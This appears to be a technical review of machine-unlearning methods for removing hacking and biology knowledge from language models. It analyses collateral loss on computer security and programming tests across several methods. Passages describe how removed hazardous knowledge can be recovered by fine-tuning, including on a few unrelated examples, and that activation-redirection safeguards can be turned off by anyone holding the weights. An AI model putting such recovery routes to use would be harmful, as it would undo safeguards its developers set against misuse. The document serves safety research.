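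Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars calculated by the standard method are usually too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The tests for both computing subjects are well below that size, so their results are worth checking with a different method.

Yi got six fewer College Computer Science questions right after RMU, but a drop of six points on this exam can't establish a loss of ability. If unlearning had made no difference to the model's ability, an answer that changed would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The evidence for a loss is strongest if six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. The chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is about 3%. If Yi lost seven right answers and gained one, the chance of a result at least that lopsided is 7%,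 and if it lost eight and gained two, the chance is 11%. Some gains are very likely, because a model that guesses on questions it used to get wrong will get some of them right.

The same method can test the Computer Security losses under the least favourable assumptions. Zephyr originally got 35 questions wrong. If it got all of those right after RMU but still scored 45%, it must have got 55 questions wrong that it had previously got right. A split at least as uneven as 55 to 35 would happen by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. In the worst case for Mixtral, the probability is below 1%, and for Yi it is far smaller. All three models' security losses are therefore statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, however the individual answers changed.

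Yi's 15-point drop under CUT is between these cases. If Yi had guessed on the 33 College Computer Science questions it originally got wrong, it would have gained about eight right answers and must have lost 23. A split that uneven has about a 1% probability of happening by chance. The drop would stop being significant only if more than half of the 33 wrong answers had become right, which seems very unlikely. CUT therefore probably damaged Yi's general computer science ability. It is less clear that RMU fixed the problem, because its 6-point drop is only 9 points smaller, and the error on that difference is about 7 points.

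### How much loss the tests could have missed

The failure to detect a loss does not show that there was none. Under Wang's rule for the error, Zephyr's change on College Computer Science could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of about 9 points to a loss of about 11. Zephyr originally scored only 25 points above chance, so it could have lost more than 40% of that margin. Yi could plausibly have lost about 15 points, also around 40% of its margin. Mixtral's plausible loss is smaller, at most 6 points, or 16% of its margin.

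Scores fell by an average of 1.3 points across the three models, which suggests that RMU causes no large, consistent loss in this subject. But all three models were tested on the same 100 questions. If those questions omit the parts of computer science closest to hacking, testing more models on them won't reveal the omission. A longer exam would help. By Wang's rule, it would need about 500 questions to detect a true fall of six points four times out of five.

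According to the published paper's abstract, RMU maintains general capabilities in areas such as computer science. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with that claim and rule out a collapse like Mixtral's in Computer Security, but they don't show that Zephyr or Yi kept their computer-science ability intact.

The security losses are real, but their size is also uncertain. Treating the two scores as results from separate exams gives a plausible range of 26 to 50 points for Yi's true loss and about 6 to 34 for Zephyr's. These ranges are too wide to support ranking the models by the 64%, 50% and 40% worked out above, or concluding from those figures that larger models lose more.

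These calculations don't account for the randomness of unlearning itself. RMU steers activations towards a random vector, so a second run with a different vector would produce a slightly different model. The table has only one score for each combination of model and method, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary. This matters little for a 38-point fall, but it is another reason not to draw conclusions from a change of a few points in College Computer Science.

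### Biology and hacking knowledge went together

Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from every unlearned model in their table, including those made with older methods. The table therefore can't show how much of any loss came from removing the cybersecurity knowledge.

The hacking half of the forget data probably caused the loss in Computer Security. The biology forget set consisted of scientific papers, which have little to do with firewalls or encryption. The biology results also suggest that unlearning mostly damages knowledge close to what each forget set covers. Under CUT, Zephyr dropped from 52.4% to 22.9% on Virology, no better than chance, but lost less than a point on College Biology. If removing biology did little to general biology, it is unlikely to have cut deeply into computer security.

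Even so, biology may account for some of the loss. Computer security borrowed much of its vocabulary from medicine, so an exam question about malware may mention viruses, infections and hosts. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues found that a single term from the biology forget set could lower an unlearned model's score on unrelated questions. The word "virus" might have this effect in a question about computers, but nobody has checked.

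College Computer Science is harder to interpret because the changes are so small. They could come from the hacking text, the biology text, or general damage from retraining the model's early layers. Chemistry gives a rough idea of the general damage, since Li and colleagues tested it but did not try to remove it. Under CUT, scores on the WMDP chemistry questions fell from 44.2% to 40.5% for Zephyr and from 54.4% to 50.2% for Yi, or 19% and 14% of above-chance accuracy. Zephyr's loss on College Computer Science was 12%, less than its loss in chemistry, a subject unrelated to hacking. Yi's was 36%, well above its loss in chemistry, which hints that the hacking text did some of the damage. Chemistry is an imperfect control, though, because it overlaps with the biology that Li and colleagues were removing, and with 412 chemistry questions, each score has an error of about 2.5 points.

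It is unclear whether removing hacking and biology knowledge together makes the computing losses look too large or too small. Training on the biology text may do additional damage. But the program alternates between the two subjects, so only half of a fixed number of updates use hacking text. A run on hacking alone could use all of them and might harm computing more than the joint run did. Settling this would require comparing an untouched model with versions that have had hacking knowledge, biology knowledge, or both removed. Li and colleagues report only the untouched model and the version with both removed.

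Three models lost much of their introductory computer security knowledge when RMU was used to remove hacking and biology knowledge together, and the hacking text was probably the main cause. The experiments did not establish a loss in general computer science under RMU, though one model probably had such a loss under CUT. An engineer deciding whether to use an unlearned model for ordinary programming work would need results from a larger exam, taken by a model with only the hacking knowledge removed.

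## Whether other methods or better retain data avoid the loss

Other unlearning methods besides RMU also damage a model's knowledge of computer security. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Li and colleagues who made WMDP) compared eleven unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and reported scores for both computing subjects. Six of the methods brought the model's WMDP-Cyber score below 30%, and five of those six also lowered its Computer Security score by 19 to 41 points. The sixth, the team's own AGT-AO, reduced the model to chance on WMDP-Cyber, while its scores in both computing subjects rose slightly.

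| Method | WMDP-Cyber | Computer Security | College Computer Science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 44.0 | 65 | 50 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24 | 15 | 24.7 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 29.9 | 37 | 49 | 57.5 |
| Gradient ascent + output matching | 26.7 | 32 | 46 | 57.6 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 45 | 49 | 57.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 26.4 | 46 | 50 | 55.9 |
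| NPO | 43.2 | 65 | 47 | 57.2 |
| NPO + retain training | 44.1 | 64 | 50 | 57.0 |
| NPO + output matching | 43.7 | 63 | 50 | 57.3 |
| SimNPO + retain training | 43.4 | 66 | 50 | 57.8 |
| Projected-gradient unlearning | 32.5 | 62 | 50 | 57.8 |
| AGT-AO | 25.3 | 68 | 51 | 58.3 |

RMU puts noise into a model's early layers. Most methods that don't use such noise still reduce computer-science ability, unless they also fail to remove the hacking knowledge. This suggests that the noise isn't what causes the loss.

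### Gradient ascent, with and without a retain set

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text. Gradient ascent lowers that probability for the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log p(x)\right]$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a passage. This loss has no minimum, because $\log p$ keeps falling as $p$ approaches zero. Training therefore goes on changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing hacking text.

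Plain gradient ascent, which uses no retain set, broke the model. It scored 15% in College Computer Science, ten points below chance. A model that guessed on all 100 questions would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so missing knowledge alone is a poor explanation. A broken model could score below chance by favoring one letter whatever the question, because exam writers don't always spread the correct answers evenly across the letters. The sample outputs also suggest that the model was broken. When asked which kind of fuzzer was likelier to reach every line of a program, it replied "Fuzzer box white black code". The formula for the share of above-chance accuracy lost gives a meaningless 140% here, so the 15% should not count as a measurement of forgotten computer science.

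The other two versions of gradient ascent add a retain set. One trains on it in the ordinary way, and the other penalises changes in the model's predictions on it. Both kept overall MMLU within one point of the original and College Computer Science within four. But Computer Security fell by 28 points with one version and 33 with the other. Those drops are 70% and more than 80% of the model's above-chance accuracy on that subject, compared with 50% for RMU.

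At each step, latent adversarial training searches for a small change to the model's activations that would make the hacking text as probable as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the text stays improbable even with that change. This removed 93% of the model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Cyber and 48% on Computer Security.

Three quite different procedures all spared general computer science but removed half or more of the model's introductory security ability, so RMU's noise target can't be the whole cause.

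### Methods that keep security knowledge by forgetting little

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gradient ascent with a brake. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's probability for the passage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses $\beta$. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, point out that such losses amount to gradient ascent with weights. Differentiating NPO's loss shows that it multiplies the push on each passage by

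$$w = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{orig}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $p$ equals $p_{\text{orig}}$, so $w$ is 1 and the method is plain gradient ascent. With $\beta$ at 1, $w$ falls to 0.18 once the passage is a tenth as probable as it was originally. This decrease prevents the runaway training that breaks a model.

In the AGT-AO comparison, the brake seems to have stopped the forgetting almost before it began. All three NPO runs left the WMDP-Cyber score within a point of the original, so it is no surprise that they barely changed the Computer Security score either. One possible reason is the length of the passages, because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 500 tokens became just 2% less likely, the whole passage would be about 24,000 times less likely, and the brake could be fully on. But length can't explain why the SimNPO variant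 also barely forgot, since it averages over the tokens and doesn't refer to the original model.

The training settings are a likelier explanation, because other researchers have used both methods to make the same model forget. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, report that NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 39.2% to 30.7%, and SimNPO lowered it to 31.6%. Both methods also reduced overall MMLU from 58.5% to about 50%, a loss of about a quarter of the model's above-chance accuracy. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) combines forgetting and overall MMLU into one score and gives NPO 0.551 on this model, which NPO could not have reached without removing about half of the above-chance accuracy on hacking questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues list only one learning rate and one number of passes for unlearning, but they tried many values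 to choose one of AGT-AO's own settings. Their NPO and SimNPO results are therefore weak evidence of how much other ability the model would lose if a developer tuned those methods until it forgot.

Koh and colleagues compared methods more fairly on a smaller model, StableLM Zephyr 3B. They took gradient ascent, NPO and six variants that weight some tokens more than others, and selected a version of each that scored about 35% on MMLU, down from 45%. The methods then differed little on WMDP-Cyber, where scores fell from 35.8% to between 28.6% and 31.3%. The model lost about half of its above-chance general knowledge, a large loss, and between 42% and 66% of its above-chance hacking knowledge. All eight methods lower the probability of the forget text, so the result may not extend to methods that work on activations.

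### Keeping forgetting away from retained knowledge

Projected-gradient unlearning and AGT-AO both try to find changes to the weights that affect the forget set and not the retain set.

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. Write $g_f$ for the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ for that of the retain loss. If training takes a step of size $\eta$ against $g_f$ alone, the retain loss changes by approximately $-\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$. When the dot product $g_f \cdot g_r$ is negative, this change is positive, so the step that forgets hacking also damages what the model should keep. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this a gradient conflict and add a penalty for it to the training loss:

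$$R = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{1 - \cos\phi}{2}\right)^{\gamma} & \text{if } \phi > 90^\circ \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients, which conflict exactly when $\phi$ is more than 90°. $\cos\phi$ is $-1$ when the gradients point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. The team set $\gamma$ to 1.

Take a model with only two weights, and suppose that $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_f = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is $-1$, so they conflict. A step of 0.1 against $g_f$ lowers the forget loss by about 0.2 and raises the retain loss by about 0.1. The cosine is $-0.71$, which makes the penalty 0.85. If $g_f$ were $(0, 1)$ instead, the same step would lower the forget loss by 0.1 and leave the retain loss alone, and the penalty would be zero. Both gradients depend on the weights, so training can reduce the penalty by moving to weights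 where the two are closer to right angles. (With $\gamma$ at 1 the penalty doesn't fade out smoothly. It shrinks towards 0.5 as the gradients approach a right angle, then drops to zero.)

Projected-gradient unlearning finds the directions that matter for the retain set and removes the part of every forgetting step that lies along them, which leaves the step at a right angle to those directions. In the example, it would reduce $(-1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. The model would forget half as fast, but the retain loss would not rise.

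On Zephyr-7B, this removed 61% of the above-chance hacking accuracy and lowered the Computer Security score by three points. At RMU's ratio of security loss to hacking loss, the drop would have been about 15 points. Because the test has 100 questions, sampling error means the true drop could be as large as about 13 points, but the method still looks like an improvement. However, it left 39% of the above-chance hacking accuracy in place.

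AGT-AO combines the penalty with a SimNPO-style forget loss, an ordinary retain loss and an attack on the activations like the one in latent adversarial training. The attack, applied at the model's tenth layer, is off during the first pass through the data. After that it runs only when the gradient is small, because attacking a model that is already changing fast tends to ruin it. SimNPO alone removed little knowledge and latent adversarial training alone caused a 19-point loss, so the penalty seems the most likely reason the model kept its security knowledge. However, the team tested the effect of AGT-AO's separate parts only on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. There, a score for general usefulness fell from 0.59 to 0.39 without the penalty, and to 0.47 when they replaced the penalty with a hard projection.

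A gradient penalty can protect only knowledge that the retain set represents. If no retain passage explains what a firewall does, $g_r$ carries little information about firewalls, and forgetting can damage that knowledge without conflicting with $g_r$. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't specify the retain text for the hacking experiment. If it was about computing, it may explain some of the benefit that the paper attributes to the penalty.

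### How much weight the AGT-AO result can bear

The difference between AGT-AO's 68% in Computer Security and RMU's 45% is too large to be sampling error. If the result is right, a developer can avoid the loss, but there are several reasons to wait for a replication.

All four scores for the original model and all four for RMU match Li and colleagues' 2024 results to the decimal. Independent runs seldom agree so closely. For example, the original Zephyr-7B scored 43.1% on WMDP-Cyber in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) but 39.2% in Yang and colleagues' tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues probably copied the two rows or tested the RMU model that the WMDP team had released. Neither would be improper, but that model had unlearned biology as well as hacking, while the AGT-AO experiment targeted only hacking, so the RMU and AGT-AO scores are not quite comparable.

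AGT-AO's score of 25.3% on the WMDP-Cyber hacking questions is also suspiciously low. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged 20 of 128 sampled WMDP-Cyber questions to be harmless. If Zephyr-7B had kept its original accuracy on that fraction of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 28%. This rough estimate suggests that AGT-AO also removed some harmless security knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with an improved score in Computer Security.

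The sample answers are mixed evidence. When asked why a Windows account had only one of two kinds of password hash, the AGT-AO model declined on the grounds that the question concerned system vulnerabilities, so it had recognised the topic. But AGT-AO must have done more than teach refusals, because SimNPO's model also declined the question and still scored 43.4% on the exam. The exam is scored on the probabilities of the four answer letters, which a refusal in words doesn't affect. Less reassuringly, the paper prints the same question, about when Orkney became part of Scotland, both as material to forget and as material to keep, with identical answers from every method.

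Most other recent papers can't confirm or refute the result, because they report only the overall MMLU score. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes that score as a sanity check, and *ICCU* (2026) uses the pooled questions from all 57 subjects to detect collateral damage. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* lowered WMDP-Cyber to 26.5% and overall MMLU by only 0.85 of a point. A drop of that size is about 119 questions, so it could include all 65 that Zephyr-7B originally got right in Computer Security.

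### How little of the exam the forget set covers

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that the loss comes from the task itself. Its method, which needs no retain set, lowers the probability of only the most surprising words in each forget passage and trains the model to keep its predictions for the other words. The method did well on benchmarks where the model has to forget particular books or invented people. But it lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score by only three to five points, and more aggressive training made the overall MMLU score collapse.

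To find out why, Hu and colleagues checked whether the hacking corpus contains the answers to the exam. They searched the corpus for the longer words in each correct answer. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the hacking questions, but many of the hacking matches were accidental. In one case, the answer contained "special" and the search matched "specially" in a document about Android graphics memory. They judged one of the first five matches to be real. Its answer was a command in Empire, a tool for controlling hacked machines, and a document in the corpus gave nearly the same command. They concluded that the corpus contains the answers to perhaps 10–15% of the questions.

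One in five of 46.1% is about 9%, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it rests on five matches. The WMDP team did not expect the corpus to contain the answers, since they wanted methods that generalise from examples to a whole subject. A method that removes only what these documents teach will therefore leave most of the exam score intact. To bring the score down to chance, it has to disrupt the model's ability to deal with the subject, and Hu and colleagues think this is how RMU gets its large reductions.

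On this view, AGT-AO would have had to generalise from the corpus to nearly every hacking question on the exam but to almost none of the related security questions. This could happen if, for example, the model learned to recognise hacking questions and answer them badly. It would then be suppressing the knowledge, which may still be in the weights.

### Retain text about computing

Training on the ordinary computing passages that the WMDP team collected but left out might not have prevented the main loss. Li and colleagues plotted the length of Yi-34B's activations on these passages during unlearning, and it stayed close to the original model's even though the passages weren't used in training. Yet the model still lost 38 points in Computer Security. Length is a crude measure, since an activation can change direction without changing length, but the graph and the exam scores both suggest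 that the model could still process ordinary computing text and that the damage was mostly in security.

The team used no search terms about security to collect these passages, so training on them would probably have helped most with College Computer Science, where RMU had done little measurable harm. To protect Computer Security, a developer would need passages on how to configure a firewall, how malware spreads and why a buffer overflow is dangerous. Such passages resemble the forget set more than any other harmless text does, so retaining them would conflict most with forgetting.

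*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* avoids part of this problem by redirecting the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It uses the retain corpus released with WMDP only as a reference for what normal activations look like, and because the weights don't change, the model can't relearn anything from that text. But all the hacking knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can turn the redirection off.

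*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* instead describes changing the form of the data, by using another language model to rewrite the WMDP corpora as questions and answers. It also describes monitoring a synthetic retain set for signs that the model was becoming incoherent. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell from 58% to 37%, a loss of 64% of its above-chance accuracy. Zephyr-7B lost 83% under RMU.

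An experiment to settle the question would run one method twice on the same model, once with Wikitext as the retain set and once with defensive-security text. It would stop both runs at the same WMDP-Cyber score and compare their Computer Security scores. If the WMDP-Cyber scores differed, a retain set that merely weakened the unlearning could appear to protect security knowledge.

### Repairing the model afterwards

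A developer could also accept the loss and then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on ordinary computing and security text. This risks bringing back the hacking knowledge too.

Li and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether RMU removed the knowledge permanently. Simple classifiers trained to predict the right answers from the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on hacking text, its WMDP-Cyber performance recovered.

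The first version of their paper left it unclear whether this text was the forget set, but the later version confirms that it was. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that ordinary computing text has the same effect.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge restored most of the hazardous abilities of models treated with RMU. In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, unlearned models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts left out of the retraining.

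Tests on invented authors give similar results, with some disagreement about NPO. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* took a model that had unlearned a set of authors with SimNPO and retrained it on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples. Within 32 steps, the model had closed 53% of the gap to the model that had not undergone unlearning. An extra loss that pushes forgotten and retained activations apart slowed the relearning but did not prevent it. The model unlearned with NPO hardly relearned in that test. Li, Zhang and colleagues, however, found that accuracy recovered by more than 60% within 20 steps for methods including NPO. AGT-AO resisted relearning better, but this test covered invented authors, not hacking, so it is unknown whether its 25.3% would hold after a repair. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up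 to mid-2026, conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set.

RMU's mechanism suggests why fine-tuning on ordinary text could restore hazardous knowledge. RMU changes only three early layers, so the later layers presumably retain whatever information about exploits they held. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on a networking manual that describes no attacks, the early layers have to produce usable activations for words such as "packet" and "port" again to predict the text. Hacking tutorials depend on the same words, so their activations become usable too, and the later layers can still process them.

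If unlearning had deleted the knowledge from all the layers, fine-tuning on the same manual would restore only what the manual teaches. Fine-tuning on harmless text can therefore test whether the knowledge was deleted, as well as repair the loss. A developer who tries it should measure WMDP-Cyber again afterwards. If the Computer Security and WMDP-Cyber scores rise together, the original loss and the original protection came from the same disruption.

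Li and colleagues don't regard fine-tuning as a serious threat to models whose weights stay private, because the company can unlearn as the last step before release. A repair has to come after unlearning, so the company would lose that safeguard. It could unlearn again after the repair, but with RMU that would presumably damage the model's security knowledge a second time.

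## What the tests ask and what they leave out

All the losses so far are drops in how many four-choice questions a model answers correctly, so their meaning depends on what the questions cover. About half of WMDP-Cyber tests whether a model can read code or network traffic, which people also do in jobs that involve no attacks. RMU barely changed scores on College Computer Science, but that test doesn't require writing a program.

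### Code reading in WMDP-Cyber

Li and colleagues sorted the 2,225 questions of the first release mainly by stage of attack.

| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 295 | 13% |
| Reconnaissance | 21 | 1% |
| Weaponisation: reading assembly code | 410 | 18% |
| Weaponisation: reading functions | 380 | 17% |
| Weaponisation: dissecting packets | 300 | 13% |
| Weaponisation: other | 365 | 16% |
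| Exploitation | 272 | 12% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 8% |

Weaponisation means finding a flaw in the target and building something that exploits it. To find flaws, an attacker has to read code, often without the original source. Anyone who has only the finished program has to read it as assembly code, which lists the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. Engineers also read assembly code when they write compilers or investigate a crash that the source code doesn't explain. Reading functions is even more common. A test question might be what a given short function does when the text it copies is too long for a fixed space (an invented example). Programmers have to answer the same question when they review a colleague's work.

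The two code-reading categories have 790 questions, or 36% of the exam. Adding packet dissection, which network administrators do when a connection fails, brings the total to 1,090, or 49%. The final version has 238 fewer questions. Even if all 238 were removed from the two code-reading categories, those categories would still make up more than a quarter of the exam.

A model that scores near chance on this exam must be getting most of the code-reading questions wrong. Unlearning may have destroyed its ability to read code, or Zephyr-7B may have had little of that ability to begin with. Before unlearning, it got 42.9% of the first release right, or about 955 questions. If it had guessed on all 1,090 questions about code and packets, it would have got about 272 of them right and needed 60% on the rest to reach that score. That is close to the 63% it scored in Computer Security. The same calculation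 roughly fits GPT-4, which scored 51.8% on the exam. If GPT-4 had guessed on code and packets and matched its Computer Security score of 84.5% on the rest, it would have scored 55%.

This doesn't prove that the models guessed, because Li and colleagues give only total scores. But a model that couldn't read code to begin with could fall to chance without losing any of that ability. A model that reads assembly well could lose much more. If a developer pushed its score down to chance, it would have to fail hundreds of questions that any good programmer could answer. Results from the small models of 2024 therefore probably understate how much ability a strong model would lose.

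Scores by topic would help show what knowledge remains after unlearning. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, built an exam with about 34,000 questions on cyberattacks and labelled each with the techniques it tests. They found that gradient ascent and NPO lowered overall accuracy by similar amounts, but that models retained knowledge of some topics, including reconnaissance and ways to evade defences. Retained knowledge of reconnaissance would have little effect on a WMDP-Cyber score. A model that answered all 21 reconnaissance questions correctly would get about 16 more right than by guessing, which would raise its overall score by about 0.7 of a percentage point.

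### Harmless questions in a hazardous exam

Some WMDP-Cyber questions test knowledge that a model should keep. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* found 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128, including one on which command changes a file's permissions and another on which command compresses files. Linux beginners learn both commands early. An ideal unlearning method would preserve this knowledge, so the score would stay above 25%.

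Write $s$ for the share of harmless questions and $a$ for the model's original accuracy on them, in per cent. If the model keeps that accuracy and guesses on everything else, then

$$\text{ideal score} = 25 + s\,(a - 25)$$

Gemma 2 9B originally got 58% of the exam right. Assuming that it did equally well on the harmless questions, its ideal score is

$$\frac{108 \times 25 + 20 \times 58}{128} \approx 30\%$$

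The researchers consider this figure conservative because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the others, and Gemma correctly answered the examples they quote. If Gemma had answered every harmless question correctly, the ideal score would be 37%. A perfect method should therefore score between 30% and 37% on this model, and a lower score would be a fault.

Their own method, LIRA, lowered Gemma's accuracy to 37%. It trains a classifier to recognise hacking questions from the model's activations, adjusts the middle layers to make the questions harder to recognise, then retrains the classifier and repeats. The score matches the top of the ideal range because the researchers set the training to run only while accuracy was 38% or higher, so it is not evidence that LIRA kept the harmless knowledge and removed the rest. RMU lowered the same model's accuracy to about 34%, which is also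 within the range.

The researchers checked for collateral loss with free-text questions about ordinary computing. They measured cross-entropy, which rises when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. It stayed the same to one decimal place under both methods. These questions are a better test than overall MMLU because they are close to the unlearned subject. But they come from Li and colleagues' ordinary computing passages, so they barely test what the model knows about firewalls. A high probability for a written answer also does not show that the model can write a working program.

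### Scores below the ideal

For Zephyr-7B, the same assumption gives the ideal score of about 28% mentioned earlier. A score well below this suggests that the model lost basics such as file permissions along with its hacking knowledge. Twenty of the 128 sampled questions (16%) were harmless, but the share in the whole exam could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which puts Zephyr's ideal score between 27% and 29%. A model that guesses on most of the 1,987 questions will also miss its expected score by a point or so by chance. Allowing for both sources of error, only a score below about 25.7% is clearly too low.

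AGT-AO's 25.3% is below that line, but the 26.5% in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* is not. However, the line is based on the assumption that Zephyr originally scored as well on the harmless questions as on the others, which seems unlikely for questions about compressing files. If it got 65% of them right, as it did in Computer Security, its ideal score would be about 31%, and 26.5% would also be clearly too low.

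RMU probably removed some harmless knowledge and left some hazardous knowledge, even though the models' total scores on WMDP-Cyber are close to ideal. The formula gives 28.0% for Zephyr, 28.9% for Yi-34B and 29.2% for Mixtral-8x7B, and after RMU the three models scored 28.2%, 29.0% and 30.8%. But they also lost between 40% and 64% of their above-chance accuracy in Computer Security, and it would be strange if they had still kept all the harmless knowledge in WMDP-Cyber. More likely, the two errors roughly cancelled out in the total. To find out, somebody would have to label every question on the exam as harmless or hazardous and score the harmless ones separately.

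Developers with different goals could dispute the labels. If 36% of the exam tests code reading and only 16% is harmless, the researchers probably counted most of the code-reading questions as hazardous. That is reasonable if a developer wants to stop a model from finding vulnerabilities, but a developer who wants a model that programs well would want it to keep answering those questions correctly. If they overlap little with the 20 harmless ones, about half the exam tests knowledge worth keeping, and Gemma's ideal score rises from 30% to about 42%. Lowering the score further would mean losing programming ability.

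Researchers count every wrong answer on WMDP-Cyber as successful forgetting, including a wrong answer about file permissions. This hides part of the collateral loss, so unlearning looks more precise than it is.

### The gap between answering and programming

The tests of what a model retains after unlearning have a different weakness. College Computer Science uses multiple-choice questions to test facts and short chains of reasoning, so the model never has to write, run or debug code.

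Many papers on hacking knowledge check even less. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports the overall MMLU score and results for history, biology, geography and human aging, so a model could lose its computer-science ability without its score falling in any of those four subjects. Lang and colleagues used a much better test, with about 2,000 questions on 23 areas of computer science. A test of that size has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 5 for an MMLU computing subject. It would be a good way to check whether RMU damages knowledge of textbook computer science, but it still only measures how well a model answers questions.

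A small rise in a model's error rate does more harm in programming because mistakes accumulate over many tokens. As an invented example, a model with a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token of a 300-token program would write a working program 74% of the time. If unlearning raised that chance to 0.2%, the success rate would fall to 55%. The same change would barely affect scores on a test that checks a single answer letter. An agent working through a long task has many more opportunities to go wrong, although it can also run its code, see the error and try again.

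Literature searches found no study in which researchers ran programs written by a model that had unlearned hacking, or used such a model as an agent. The nearest evidence comes from models that unlearned particular pieces of code.

### Programming tests after code unlearning

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, trained CodeLlama-7B on 100 code files until it had memorised them, then tried to make it forget them with four existing methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. They measured the damage with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that counts a program as correct only if it passes the problem's tests. The methods achieved about 90% on the team's measure of forgetting, but the HumanEval pass rate fell by more than 60%. Some of the models refused to write code, while others repeated a common token or wrote code that broke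 the rules of the language.

The experiment's setup made damage to programming more likely, because none of the four methods used a retain set and the team chose the learning rates that gave the best forgetting. A developer who wanted to preserve programming ability would have used a retain set and chosen the learning rates differently. Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the model forget 1,916 examples of insecure code. This is closer to cybersecurity, but it aims to stop the model from writing insecure code, not to remove its knowledge of attacks. They found that the damage to programming generally grew with the length of the code to be forgotten and was worst for whole files.

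Their own method, PROD, gives the model something to write in place of the forgotten code. At each position, it sets the probability of the original token to zero, discards the least likely alternatives, and trains the model towards the remaining probabilities, rescaled to total 100%. If the original model gave one function name a 60% chance and two others 25% and 15%, forgetting the first would raise the others to 62.5% and 37.5%. Gradient ascent only lowers the first name's probability, without controlling what replaces it. PROD best balanced forgetting with programming ability in all the team's tasks.

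It did worse when another team tested it. *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen existing methods with its own, using 300 pieces of Python code to forget and 8,280 to keep. The team counted how many problems each model solved in extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The second column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the model's output matches the code it should have forgotten.

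| Method | Match with forgotten code | HumanEval+ (of 164) | MBPP+ (of 378) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.485 | 78 | 225 |
| Trained without the code | 0.091 | 71 | 227 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.303 | 79 | 225 |
| Gradient difference | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 0.481 | 76 | 221 |
| PROD | 0.230 | 64 | 212 |
| FLAT | 0.076 | 43 | 200 |
| SimNPO + output matching | 0.098 | 79 | 220 |
| UNBIND | 0.004 | 76 | 219 |

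Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, left the model unable to solve a single problem, yet it would tie for the best method if judged only by the second column. RMU kept the model's programming ability but removed almost none of the targeted knowledge, so its good scores here don't show that programming ability survives when RMU does remove that knowledge.

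The SimNPO result is more encouraging. The model reproduced the forgotten code about as little as one that had never trained on it, and it solved about as many problems as before. Forgetting code evidently doesn't have to damage programming ability. But the result depends on the model, since the same method cut CodeLlama-7B's MBPP+ score from 125 problems to 77.

UNBIND did well on both models, which lost at most two problems on HumanEval+ and six on MBPP+. It doesn't change the weights, so the forgotten code is still in them. Instead, it monitors one layer's activations while the model runs. When they resemble the activations for the forgotten code, it shifts them in a direction that makes the model less likely to produce that code.

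These tests also start from a slightly unusual model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could solve 121 HumanEval+ problems before the team trained it on the code it would later forget, and 78 afterward. That drop was bigger than the one most of the unlearning methods then caused. Any change to a model's weights can damage its programming ability, so some of the loss after unlearning may come from the retraining itself rather than from what the model forgets.

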